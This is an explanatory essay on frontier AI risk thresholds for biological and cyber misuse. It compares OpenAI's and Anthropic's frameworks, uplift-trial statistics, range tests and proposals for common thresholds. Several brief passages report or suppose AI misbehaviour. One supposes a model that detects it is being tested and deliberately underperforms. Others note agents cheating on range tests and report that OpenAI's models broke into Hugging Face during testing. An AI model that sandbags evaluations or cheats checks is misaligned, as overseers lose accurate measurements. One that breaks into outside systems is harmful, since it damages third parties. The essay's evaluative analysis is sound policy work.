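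OpenAI measures how much its models help compared with the tools available in 2021. This baseline stays fixed as new models come out, so a series of small improvements can still add up to a High rating. A trial that compares AI with today's internet uses a different baseline, because today's internet is full of AI-written answers.

OpenAI's risk levels do not account well for trained people who want to make a known weapon. The lowest level includes a model that "lowers barriers to experts", and the Critical level covers experts only when the threat is new. A model that greatly sped up a trained biologist's work on a known threat could therefore stay at the lowest level as long as novices kept failing.

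The two OpenAI documents also define severe harm differently. In the April 2025 framework, it means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the governance framework, which OpenAI wrote to comply with new laws, the threshold is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Both documents use the same tier descriptions, although the hardest stage of a small attack may not be the hardest stage of a very large one.

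### How Anthropic rewrote its upper threshold

Until May 2026, CB-2 applied to a model that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to produce weapons capable of far more destruction than past catastrophes. In April, Anthropic acknowledged in its system card for Opus 4.7 that many models already fit a literal reading of this description. It argued that this reading missed the risk the company was concerned about, and said it would probably change the wording.

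Anthropic revised its CB-2 threshold on 26 May, in version 3.3 of its scaling policy. To meet it, a model now has to "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that is the main barrier to new weapons. That means a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists. CB-2 is now close to a test of whether a model can supply the last step a team is missing, in this case the specialist's work.

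The change mattered almost immediately, when Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June. Anthropic judged that the model did not reach CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. Under the old wording, that would have been very close to saying the model had crossed the threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's August risk report took the same position on its models generally.

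There is a reasonable case for the rewrite, because "significant help" could describe a good literature search, and a threshold that every leading model crosses can no longer be used to identify which models need more protection. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new version covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce experts and leaves out other ways it could help. Suppose a team has a 2% chance of success without a world-leading specialist and a 20% chance with one. A model that raised the 2% to 8% would quadruple the risk from that team, but it might not count under the new version because it would be a poor substitute for the specialist.

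### Question tests

The easiest evidence to gather comes from questions with known answers. OpenAI uses automated tests mainly for screening. Some can show that a model hasn't reached a threshold, but a high score doesn't establish that it has.

A high score on a virology test is weak evidence that a model can replace specialists. Specialists average about 22% on one such test. According to Anterola and colleagues, GPT-4o, released in 2024, scores about 30% and GPT-5.5 about 52%. Mythos 5.1 scores 58%. Models have outscored specialists for several generations, but Anthropic still doesn't think its models can replace the best specialists.

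Small differences on this test mean even less, because the ranking of two models can change with how the test is run. Under Anthropic's recently updated method, Mythos 5 scores 59% and Opus 5 scores 55%. Under the old method, Mythos 5 scores 56% and Opus 5 scores 59%.

High scores are also a problem on longer tasks, which an AI agent works through on a computer. Mythos 5.1 scored 81% and 87% on two of them, and Anthropic treats scores above 80% as notable. Tests of biological design still leave more room for improvement. On one, Mythos Preview outperformed about three quarters of the human participants. Anthropic considered this result an early sign of CB-2 ability, necessary but not sufficient for it.

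### What an uplift ratio of 1.97 means

In Anthropic's expert uplift trials, people write plans with or without a model, and graders score the plans. The uplift ratio is the average score with the model divided by the average score without it. Anterola and colleagues give ratios of 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, just short of the signal level of 2 that Anthropic set in advance. Anthropic's testers then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, with more critical errors.

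The 1.97 figure is a ratio of scores, not success rates, so it does not mean the model is 98.5% of the way to danger. A plan that earns 90% of the points can still fail if the missing 10% includes something essential. The ratio also depends heavily on how the group without AI scores. If that group averages more than half of the available points, the ratio cannot reach 2, however good the model is.

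Anthropic's samples were small, and Anterola and colleagues note that the company reported its ratios without confidence intervals. Those intervals could be wide. For example, if ten people without AI averaged 30 points, with a standard deviation of 10, and ten people with AI averaged 59, with a standard deviation of 15, the ratio would be 1.97, with a 95% interval from about 1.5 to 2.6. Each trial would need more than 400 people per group to distinguish a true ratio of 1.82 from a true ratio of 1.97 four times out of five. The rise from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 and the decline afterwards could therefore easily be noise.

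A trial can also underestimate a model that notices it is being tested and holds back. Anterola and colleagues suggest that Opus 4.6 may have done this. Suppose a model's true ratio is 2.2, but in a fifth of the sessions it recognises the test and gives no useful help. The measured ratio would be 1.96, just below the signal level. Recruiting more participants would reduce the noise but not this bias, so the result would look more certain while still being too low.

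Evaluators can partly correct for models that refuse or underperform in tests. For its tests with people, Anthropic mostly used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without the training that makes it refuse. Even that version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks, though Anthropic believes this didn't significantly affect its conclusions. Under OpenAI's framework, evaluators should either overcome such refusals and underperformance or use a conservative upper bound on what the model could do.

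### What experts made of the newest models

In its April 2026 assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic concluded that no single plan was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. Such plans could be rare even if each trait were fairly common. If a fifth of all plans were highly uplifted, a fifth were likely to succeed, and the two traits were unrelated, only 4% of plans would have both, and a set of ten would include no such plan about two-thirds of the time. The combination may be even rarer, because people who can write a workable plan need less help from the model.

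For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked experts to develop attack scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. A 0 means nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, a 3 means help comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a 4 means rare insights that a world-leading expert could provide. The biologists' median score was 2, and none of the experts gave the model a 4. Of the three chemists, two gave it a 3 and one gave it a 0.

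The CB-2 verdict depends a lot on whether anyone gives a 4 on the scale from 0 to 4. A small panel whose members can differ by three points is a poor way to decide that. A merely good specialist may also fail to recognise advice that only a handful of people in the world could give.

The same exercises show that the user's knowledge still matters. Experts rated the scenarios they had guided as largely feasible. When Anthropic's science fellows attempted a similar task, raters found their plans only marginally feasible, with significant gaps. The model tended to start with optimistic plans and revise them when challenged, so its errors remained when the user didn't know what to challenge. Some of its figures were guesses.

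One reason Anthropic gives for keeping Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 is that the model makes mistakes that take significant expertise to catch. But the attacker CB-2 describes is a well-resourced team, which could presumably employ competent biologists. The mistakes count against substitution only if those biologists would miss them too. Errors are harder to catch in biology than in hacking, though, because a planning error in the laboratory may come to light only after weeks of work, whereas a failed exploit is obvious immediately.

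Anthropic also ran a defensive exercise. Five teams had 16 hours to plan a response to a hypothetical crop disease with the model's help. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds apart, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic concluded that generalists with AI largely overcome the gap in expertise.

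Five teams are too few to support much of a conclusion. Even if the two specialist teams had ranked first and second, chance alone would produce that result one time in ten. All five teams had the model, so the exercise can't show how large the gap would have been without it. Seven of the nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, but nobody tested that.

On 22 September, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Mythos 5.2 followed in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the biology findings from its system card. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports made with Opus 5.5. If the teams again had 16 hours, or two working days, that suggests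 a speed-up of about seven and a half times, compared with about four for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment".

A threshold based only on whether a model can replace a specialist doesn't account for those saved days. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 doesn't reach CB-2, but asks what result would have been high enough. Anterola and colleagues point out that since at least version 3.2, Anthropic's policy has not specified in advance which test results would mean that a model had crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz also doubts that these methods would catch a sudden jump in advance.

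Anthropic placed both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. That verdict matters somewhat less than it might, because Anthropic still gave Mythos 5.1 the expanded biological safeguards it had chosen for Mythos 5.

### Information when other barriers remain

The companies' strongest reason for calm is that an attacker needs information, materials, practical skill and an organisation that can coordinate the work, and the chances of overcoming each of these barriers multiply together. If, for example, those chances are 50%, 10%, 10% and 20%, the overall chance of success is 1 in 1,000. Perfect information from AI would raise it only to 1 in 500.

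That calculation assumes that better information leaves the other barriers unchanged. If good advice also raised the chance of overcoming the skill barrier from 10% to 30%, the overall chance would be 6 in 1,000, six times the starting value. In the novice trials, some failures that looked like poor bench skill began with a faulty plan, so the information and skill barriers are at least partly connected.

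The reassurance also depends on barriers that hardly anyone measures. Most tests cover information and some aspects of skill. Anterola and colleagues find that there are no agreed tests of what AI adds at the later stages of the chain, where the potential consequences are greatest. They regard the physical and practical barriers as real today but expect them to weaken, and they want assessors to keep checking them.

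### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons proliferation at George Mason University, argues from history in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that the barriers are strong. She compared the large American and Soviet programmes with smaller covert ones and found that money, materials and trained scientists did not guarantee results. Much of the important knowledge belonged to teams that had worked together for years, and it was easily lost when people left and hard to transfer to new sites. Secrecy made this worse by keeping colleagues from learning from one another.

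If she is right, a model that answers every question correctly still can't give an attacker a working team, because it can't make people trust each other, stay in their jobs or share their failures.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue instead that safety assessments give too much weight to tacit knowledge and to inadequate benchmarks, and so create a false sense of security. They cite evidence that a person working alone has completed demanding technical work, and that specialists have tried to write down procedures that others might expect to require personal instruction.

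The two sides partly mean different things by tacit knowledge. Some of it is tacit only because nobody has written it down, and a model could supply it once somebody does. Some is physical skill, which a model can at best coach. Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence is strongest on a third kind, which is spread across a group. One person's success shows that the barrier is not absolute, but not how many others tried and failed. A history of troubled programmes may overstate the barrier, because none of them had an adviser that was available at all hours and had read the literature.

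AI might also weaken the organisational barrier indirectly, by reducing the number of people an attacker needs. A team of ten has 45 pairs of people who may have to share what they know, while a team of three has three. A smaller group would also keep a secret more easily without cutting its members off from each other.

Progress in laboratory automation is a reason not to rely on skill as a permanent barrier. Anterola and colleagues describe one project in which AI agents designed 92 antibody fragments that passed laboratory tests, and another that links AI agents to smart glasses and robots to help people during experiments. None of the projects they cite comes near a complete weapon. Automation may also replace the skill barrier with an access barrier, because the equipment's owners can refuse to let strangers use it. The second condition of OpenAI's Critical level describes what would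 happen if that barrier failed too.

Neither side has measured how much of the remaining difficulty AI removes. The historical evidence gives good reason to doubt that a high score on a question test means an attacker could succeed. But because it predates AI that could coach people, it is weaker evidence that the barriers will last.

### Why no public test covers the whole chain

Evaluators can simulate a complete attack on a cyber range without hurting anyone, then reset the range and run the attack again. A real equivalent in biology would mean making a weapon, which the Biological Weapons Convention prohibits. Researchers can use harmless substitutes for some laboratory stages, as the novice trials did, but they learn little from the results about obtaining restricted materials or organising a secret group. Publishing a detailed account of where people failed could also help an attacker.

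Evaluators therefore study parts of the chain or judge plans on paper. Anterola and colleagues looked for but did not find an exercise that covered the whole chain, gave a probability for each stage, compared the result with an explicit baseline, and had support across companies. A 2024 RAND study compared attack plans by teams with and without AI and found no statistically significant difference, but it scored each plan as a whole. Anthropic's uplift trials come closer to covering the full chain, but only Anthropic runs them and outsiders can't repeat them. The expert estimates for ransomware give a probability for each stage, but they concern hacking, not biology.

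A consortium led by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, is working on a common method for biology. Even a good method would only produce estimates of what people could do. A panel of biologists may not know much about weapons or the defences an attacker would meet, so Anterola and colleagues want the panels to include specialists in biology, weapons and defences.

### Why there is so little to calibrate against

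Forecasters can check estimates about ransomware against thousands of incidents, but sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that Anterola and colleagues put the rate of successful ones at effectively zero. The few cases on record also differ greatly in who attacked and how. None of the three terms in the formula for expected harm has a reliable observed value.

How much a record of no successful attacks reveals about the difficulty depends on how many groups have tried. If 50 capable groups had tried and all had failed, a 5% chance of success per attempt would look doubtful, since 50 failures in a row would happen only about 8% of the time. If nobody had tried, the record would be no evidence of difficulty. Attackers and governments both have reasons to keep failures secret, so outsiders can't easily tell how many attempts there have been.

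Waiting for more data won't help assessors soon. If AI doubled the yearly chance of a successful attack from 1% to 2%, the chance of a decade without one would fall only from 90% to 82%. Ten years without an attack would therefore give assessors almost no evidence about whether the risk had changed.

Records of attempted misuse are the closest thing to a warning sign. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases from the company's September threat report in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Such records can't establish what the scientists intended or whether they could have finished the work. But all five cases involved scientists, whereas the lower thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI concern people with only a basic technical background.

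## Should thresholds follow the last missing step?

AI companies' thresholds differ in what they measure and how much evidence they require, so outsiders can't easily tell whether two companies are equally cautious. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed common minimum thresholds that independent evaluators could check. Their thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons both depend on the stages where attempts have been stalling. In this section, "the last missing step" means the bottleneck step.

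### What would trigger safeguards

For cyber risk, a company would have to add safeguards once its model completes The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from start to finish at a rate distinguishable from zero. An agent that completes the attack has no missing step, at least on that network. Anterola and colleagues chose zero partly because it is hard to dispute. Companies could argue about whether safeguards should start at 5% or 10%, but no model had completed the attack before 2026.

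This would be the lowest of several cyber thresholds. Higher ones would apply when AI can find unknown flaws (zero-days) by itself and when it can break into hardened targets. An AI system called TitanCA has already found 203 confirmed zero-days in open-source software.

For biological risk, the trigger would be uplift at the limiting stages, where the barriers are mainly physical or require practical skill. Specialists would estimate how much a model raises the chance of success at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates. Safeguards would start if, for example, the model doubled the chance of completing the whole chain at the 90th percentile of the simulated results. The gains would have to come mostly from the limiting stages, so that a model couldn't trigger the threshold just by answering questions well. Nobody has collected these estimates, and Anterola and colleagues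 present the rule as a target for research, not something a company could apply today.

Using the 90th percentile makes this rule more cautious than it may look, because only a tenth of the simulated results have to reach a doubling to trigger it. In the Active Site laboratory trial, the pooled estimate was that AI multiplied novices' completion rate by 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The 90th percentile of that estimate is roughly 1.9 to 2, just short of the trigger. A smaller trial with the same best estimate would have had a wider interval and crossed it. The Active Site trial covered ordinary laboratory tasks, not the limiting stages of an attack, so it can't settle whether a model meets the proposed threshold. But it shows that greater uncertainty would strengthen the case for safeguards, which gives a company that thinks its model is safe a reason to pay for better evidence.

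### The confidence bound

Anterola and colleagues don't want the cyber decision to depend on one lucky run. They would fix the number of attempts in advance and calculate a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, which is a range of true success rates compatible with the result. If a model's true success rate were at the lower end of that range, it would do at least as well as it did only 2.5% of the time. Safeguards would start if the lower end was above zero.

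| Completed runs out of 10 | Example | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Opus 4.6 | 0% to 31% |
| 1 | Kimi K3 | 0.3% to 45% |
| 2 | GPT-5.5, as first reported | 3% to 56% |
| 3 | Mythos Preview, April | 7% to 65% |
| 6 | Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 26% to 88% |

The rule is meant to guard against a fluke, but in practice it starts safeguards after any completed run. A model with a true success rate of zero can never succeed, so a single success puts the lower end of the interval above zero, however many attempts there were. To guard against a fluke, the lower end would have to exceed some positive rate. A bar of 1%, for example, would require two completions in ten attempts, but the companies could then dispute the choice of 1%.

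Acting on one success is probably right anyway. Agents sometimes cheat in these tests, but evaluators can check for that by reading the log of the run. Missing a capable model is the more dangerous error. A model that finishes the task 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing all ten attempts, and would then need no safeguards under this rule. With 30 attempts, the chance of missing it falls to 4%.

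A stricter rule would use the upper end of the interval and exempt a model only when its true rate is probably low. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 72 failed attempts in a row. AISI paid $85 for a run with Opus 4.6, so 72 attempts at that price would cost about $6,100, a small expense for a company releasing a leading model.

### The fixed token budget

The proposal also fixes the budget at 100 million tokens per attempt and specifies one harness, the software through which the model runs commands. Agents get further with more tokens, so without a fixed budget a company could avoid the threshold by stopping its tests early. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never finishes within 100 million tokens might finish with more.

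A token limit can also understate the risk from cheap models. According to AISI, 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 but only $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a downloadable model. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro with about 70 times as many tokens as AISI tested. This may not matter much for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did poorly on AISI's ranges, but it will matter when a cheap model is also good at these tasks. Evaluators could prepare by testing each model at a fixed price as well as a fixed number of tokens.

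### Five premises

The argument for placing a threshold at the last missing step needs five premises:

1. The harm requires every stage of the chain.
2. One stage is missing for the attackers of concern.
3. Those attackers can't replace it by taking another route or hiring someone.
4. A test can show when AI supplies it.
5. Safeguards can follow in time.

If all five are true, there is a strong case for tying thresholds to the last missing step. Until AI supplies that step, its improvements on other steps add no risk from these attackers, so earlier safeguards would inconvenience legitimate users without protecting anyone.

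But attackers can often do harm without completing every step. A ransomware group that steals data but fails to encrypt anything can still demand money, and a victim who refuses to pay still has to repair the damage. Ending the chain wherever the harm occurs would solve this, but each size of harm would then need its own chain, and each chain may have a different missing step. Anterola and colleagues designed their biological threshold around mass-casualty attacks. They acknowledge that it could fail to trigger for attacks already covered by SB-53, California's law on advanced AI, which treats more than 50 deaths in a single incident as catastrophic.

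Attackers also rarely lack exactly one stage. A novice may lack several, and a state may lack none. Many stages are hard but possible, and AI may improve several of them at once. If three stages each succeed 10% of the time and AI raises each to 20%, the chance of completing the chain rises eightfold, even though all three are still hard and AI hasn't supplied a missing step. Assessors can set a separate threshold for each class of attacker and count a stage as missing if it succeeds less often than some stated rate. This accounts for differences between attackers but would still miss small gains spread over several stages.

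In cybercrime, an attacker who can't do a stage can often buy it. Some criminals specialise in breaking into networks and selling the access to others. Meta's cyber thresholds reflect this market. According to Jackson and colleagues, they depend on whether AI could automate an attack for significantly less than the same service costs on the black market. Hiring costs money, skilled people are scarce, and any of them might talk to the police. AI that replaces a hired specialist therefore increases the risk by making the attack cheaper and safer for the attacker, even though the step was never missing. An attacker would probably find it much harder to hire a specialist for a biological attack, though some of the stages can be done in more than one way.

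Another difficulty is that the cyber proposal tests an AI agent working alone, but the argument is about an attacker with AI help, who may finish chains that the agent can't. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, similarly criticized OpenAI's High level for cyber risk, which refers to automating attacks, because he thought AI might "massively boost humans" before it automated anything. Evaluators could instead test people and AI together, with help at every step except the one thought to be missing. This would be fairly easy on a cyber range, which evaluators can reset and reuse. In biology it would take months, and for some stages nobody could do it safely.

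The last premise depends on who controls the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that eleven days after the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical, a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still paused and had not been moved to systems that met its new security standard. Monitoring added about 20% to the cost of the computing it covered. OpenAI could absorb the delay because nobody else had the model. The same approach can work for other companies that are willing to wait, but it offers no protection once people have downloaded a model. It may also come too late to prevent accidents during testing, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, before the company announced its concerns about Astra.

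### More attacks of the same kind

The argument fails most clearly for ordinary cybercrime such as phishing, because the attackers weren't missing a step in the first place. Anterola and colleagues assume 80 million phishing attempts a year without AI, a 10% success rate and $10,000 of harm per success, which comes to $80 billion. They then suppose that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add 16 million attempts, of which 12% would succeed. The extra harm would be:

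16 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion a year

Most of this comes from the increase in the number of attempts. The extra attempts would add $16 billion even if they succeeded no more often than the old ones.

The same model shows how little of the added harm depends on finishing The Last Ones:

| Completion rate on the range | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| None | $49.9 billion |
| 2 of 10 | $55.9 billion |
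| 6 of 10 | $67.9 billion |

Nearly three quarters of the harm is therefore present before the proposed threshold triggers. Anterola and colleagues chose many of these values to illustrate the method, so the totals are not forecasts. The totals also leave out any help AI gives defenders, which is probably greatest against common attacks such as phishing. If defensive AI prevented 75% of the added harm from phishing, simple malware and similar attacks, the highest total would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion.

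A threshold based on cost can cover help given to experts who could already do the work. According to Jackson and colleagues, Magic, a company that develops AI for programming, has a threshold that applies when its model makes it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to find new zero-days or break critical infrastructure. A threshold based on a missing step would not cover an expert who could already do these things.

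### Thresholds on expected harm

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses the most direct alternative, which is to state how much risk is too much. Other industries already do this. Under US aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not occur more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable if it is above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable if it is below 1 in a million.

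A limit on expected harm doesn't depend on any particular attack chain, so it covers cheaper and more frequent attacks as well as new ones. It also lets a company compare cyber and biological risks in the same units. A company that sets capability thresholds for each separately may accidentally accept much more risk in one than in the other.

Nobody can estimate AI risks very reliably, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to estimate low. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that decision to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mostly on those thresholds when deciding what to release. They argue that governments have the most legitimate claim to decide how much risk is acceptable.

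Anterola and colleagues follow this advice and use expected harm to inform their cyber threshold. They compare their totals with $1 billion a year, a figure taken from SB-53, which applies it to a single incident. They estimate that existing cybercrime causes $500 billion of harm a year, so a model that increased it by 0.2% would reach the limit. Email and search engines would presumably exceed it too. This suggests that anyone setting a limit on harm also has to decide how to count benefits, which is one of the value judgements that Koessler and colleagues want settled before a number is chosen.

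The calculation is still useful for judging safeguards. To bring $67.9 billion below $1 billion, a company would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have if the model were public. The $500 billion estimate could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so the required figure ranges from roughly 7% down to 0.7%. Even 7% would require very good identity checks and monitoring, and Anterola and colleagues don't claim that any company has achieved it.

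### Triggering earlier

Another option is to keep the range test but start safeguards before any model completes it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues argue in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. They also want each threshold paired with a measurable standard for the safeguards and a commitment to pause if the company can't meet that standard. Stein-Perlman recommends a "safety buffer", a conservative allowance for what a model might do with better tools or prompting than the evaluators used.

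Results from The Last Ones give some idea of how much warning a margin might provide. With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.5 averaged 11 of the 32 steps in November 2025. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 in February 2026, and Mythos Preview completed a run in April. A trigger set at an average of 16 steps would have come two months before the first completed run, and one set at 11 steps would have come more than four months before it.

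The margin is hard to choose in advance. In November 2025, nobody could have known whether the next 21 steps would take models four months or two years, and safeguards introduced two years early would have blocked a lot of legitimate security work. The right margin depends on how long safeguards take to build and how fast models are improving. Both are easier to estimate than the harm from an attack, so a company could at least explain its choice.

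### Watching every stage

Assessors could also set an indicator for each stage, such as a benchmark for reconnaissance and another for lateral movement. They would then notice if three stages improved together, which a test for the last missing step would miss. The Bayesian networks that Jackson and colleagues recommend could combine the indicators into one estimate of risk.

Alarms from several indicators would be hard to interpret without some way of combining them. With 14 indicators, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one would go off falsely about half the time. In biology, some of the limiting stages still have no agreed tests, so assessors would lack indicators where they most need them.

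| Basis for a cyber threshold | When it would have triggered | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| First completed run on The Last Ones | April 2026 | Gives no warning beforehand |
| Average of 11 of the 32 steps | November 2025 | The margin is partly a guess |
| $1 billion a year in added harm | Before any model finished the range, on Anterola and colleagues' figures | Depends on unreliable estimates |
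| An indicator for every stage | Depends on the levels chosen | False alarms, and no tests for some stages |

An assessor can combine these approaches. Expected harm is the best guide to which attacks matter and how much risk to accept, while an earlier trigger gives a company time to build safeguards. The first completed chain is a good deadline for having those safeguards working. It comes too late to be the only trigger, and it doesn't cover attackers who had no missing step.

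### April 2026 as a test

Two releases in April 2026 show what a threshold does and doesn't change. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity, introduced safeguards, launched a trusted-access programme for defenders and published its test results. Anterola and colleagues judged that Mythos Preview also met OpenAI's definition of High, but its developer, Anthropic, had no formal cyber threshold. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had described the danger but left the exact threshold for later. Version 3.0 dropped the cyber category on 24 February, six weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

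Anterola and colleagues describe Mythos Preview as substantially stronger than GPT-5.5, but they compare its later checkpoint with GPT-5.5's first reported score. On AISI's revised figures, the two models were level on this range when they came out. The comparison holds even if neither model was stronger, because both had finished the range and only one company had a rule that applied.

Although it had no threshold, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general release and gave it to selected organisations, mainly for defensive work. It limited its model more tightly than the company with a threshold did. A critic of thresholds could fairly conclude that good judgement matters more than a written rule.

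But outsiders can't hold a company to good judgement. Stelling and colleagues explain that SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold to violate. If it had released Mythos Preview to everyone, regulators would have had nothing specific in its policy to enforce. The same would be true if it released a similar model to everyone later. Under the proposed common threshold, both companies would have had to add safeguards in April, and an independent evaluator could have confirmed it, although no existing body could have punished either company for refusing.

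OpenAI's threshold also took effect earlier than the proposed one would have. The company had been treating some of its models as High since February, when no model had yet finished The Last Ones. Waiting for proof that AI could complete a whole chain would have left it about two months less to prepare safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July. Later that month, Anterola and colleagues still described the company as having no cyber threshold, though the wording they compared came from version 3.0. Jackson and colleagues point out that a separate Anthropic document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, sorts AI-enabled cyberattacks into levels of risk without explicitly calling them thresholds. The scaling policy has also become less strict in general. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original version committed Anthropic to pausing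 development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. How well a new cyber threshold protected people would depend on what the policy required once a model crossed it.

### How long before anyone can download the same ability

Safeguards on a closed model stop being a barrier when a downloadable model can do the same things. Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 estimate that downloadable models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. The leading downloadable model in that comparison was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In the summer, AISI had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. CAISI likewise found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as good at cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, released in February.

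AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have an equivalent model without safeguards. The downloadable models have few safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

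If a threshold is set at the last missing step, defenders may have less time than these averages suggest. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones about three months after Mythos Preview, so a defender who had planned on six months would have been three months late. Both figures can be right, because Epoch AI compares overall scores, while Kimi K3 needed only one success in ten attempts to show that it could complete the chain.

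A delay of several months before a downloadable model matches a closed one has some value if defenders use it, so Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* went too far when it argued in June that progress in downloadable models had made the dispute about limiting access to Mythos Preview irrelevant. But the delay is short compared with the time many organisations need to replace old systems. Suppose a hospital needs ten months to do so and a downloadable model arrives six months after the closed one. A threshold that triggers on the first completed run leaves the hospital exposed for four months. A warning four months earlier would close that gap if somebody acted on it.

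Downloadable models also need a wider margin because their developers can't withdraw them if attackers later find better ways to use them. If another tenfold increase in tokens helped Opus 4.6 as much as the last one did, a billion tokens would take it from 16 steps of The Last Ones to about 22, Mythos Preview's average in April. Such a run would cost around $850 at the price AISI paid. This extrapolation could easily be wrong, but a company about to publish a model's weights could test it for a few thousand dollars.

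### Does publishing the bottleneck help attackers?

Anyone can learn from a public threshold roughly where attacks fail. In the simplest model, this helps attackers more than defenders. In the earlier five-stage example, stage C succeeds 10% of the time, the other stages 70% to 90%, and the whole chain 4.5%. An attacker who could perfect one stage, chosen at random, would raise the chance of completing the chain to 13.5% on average. One who knew to choose C would raise it to 45%. Knowing about C doesn't help a defender, because halving the success rate of any stage halves the chance of completing the chain.

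Real attackers seldom have to choose at random. Experienced criminals know from their own failures which stages give them trouble, and the names of the stages have been public for years. Defenders also benefit more than the model implies, because some stages are cheaper to defend than others and because they need to know which stage AI is about to make easier. Publishing success rates for named stages therefore probably does more good than harm for common cyberattacks. The case for publishing is weaker in biology. Very few people have attempted biological attacks, so a public account of where they fail could teach an attacker something that would otherwise take years to learn.

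The amount of detail matters a great deal. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. Unlike the name of a stage, a fix reveals which lines of code were vulnerable, and AI could work out the exploit from there.

Companies can therefore publish many details of a cyber threshold, including the test range, budget, number of attempts and completion rate, without describing how an agent got past any particular step. For biology, a company could announce that a model had crossed the threshold and let a regulator or independent evaluator examine the estimates for each stage privately. The public would have to trust that regulator or evaluator, which is a drawback, but a smaller one than having to trust the company.
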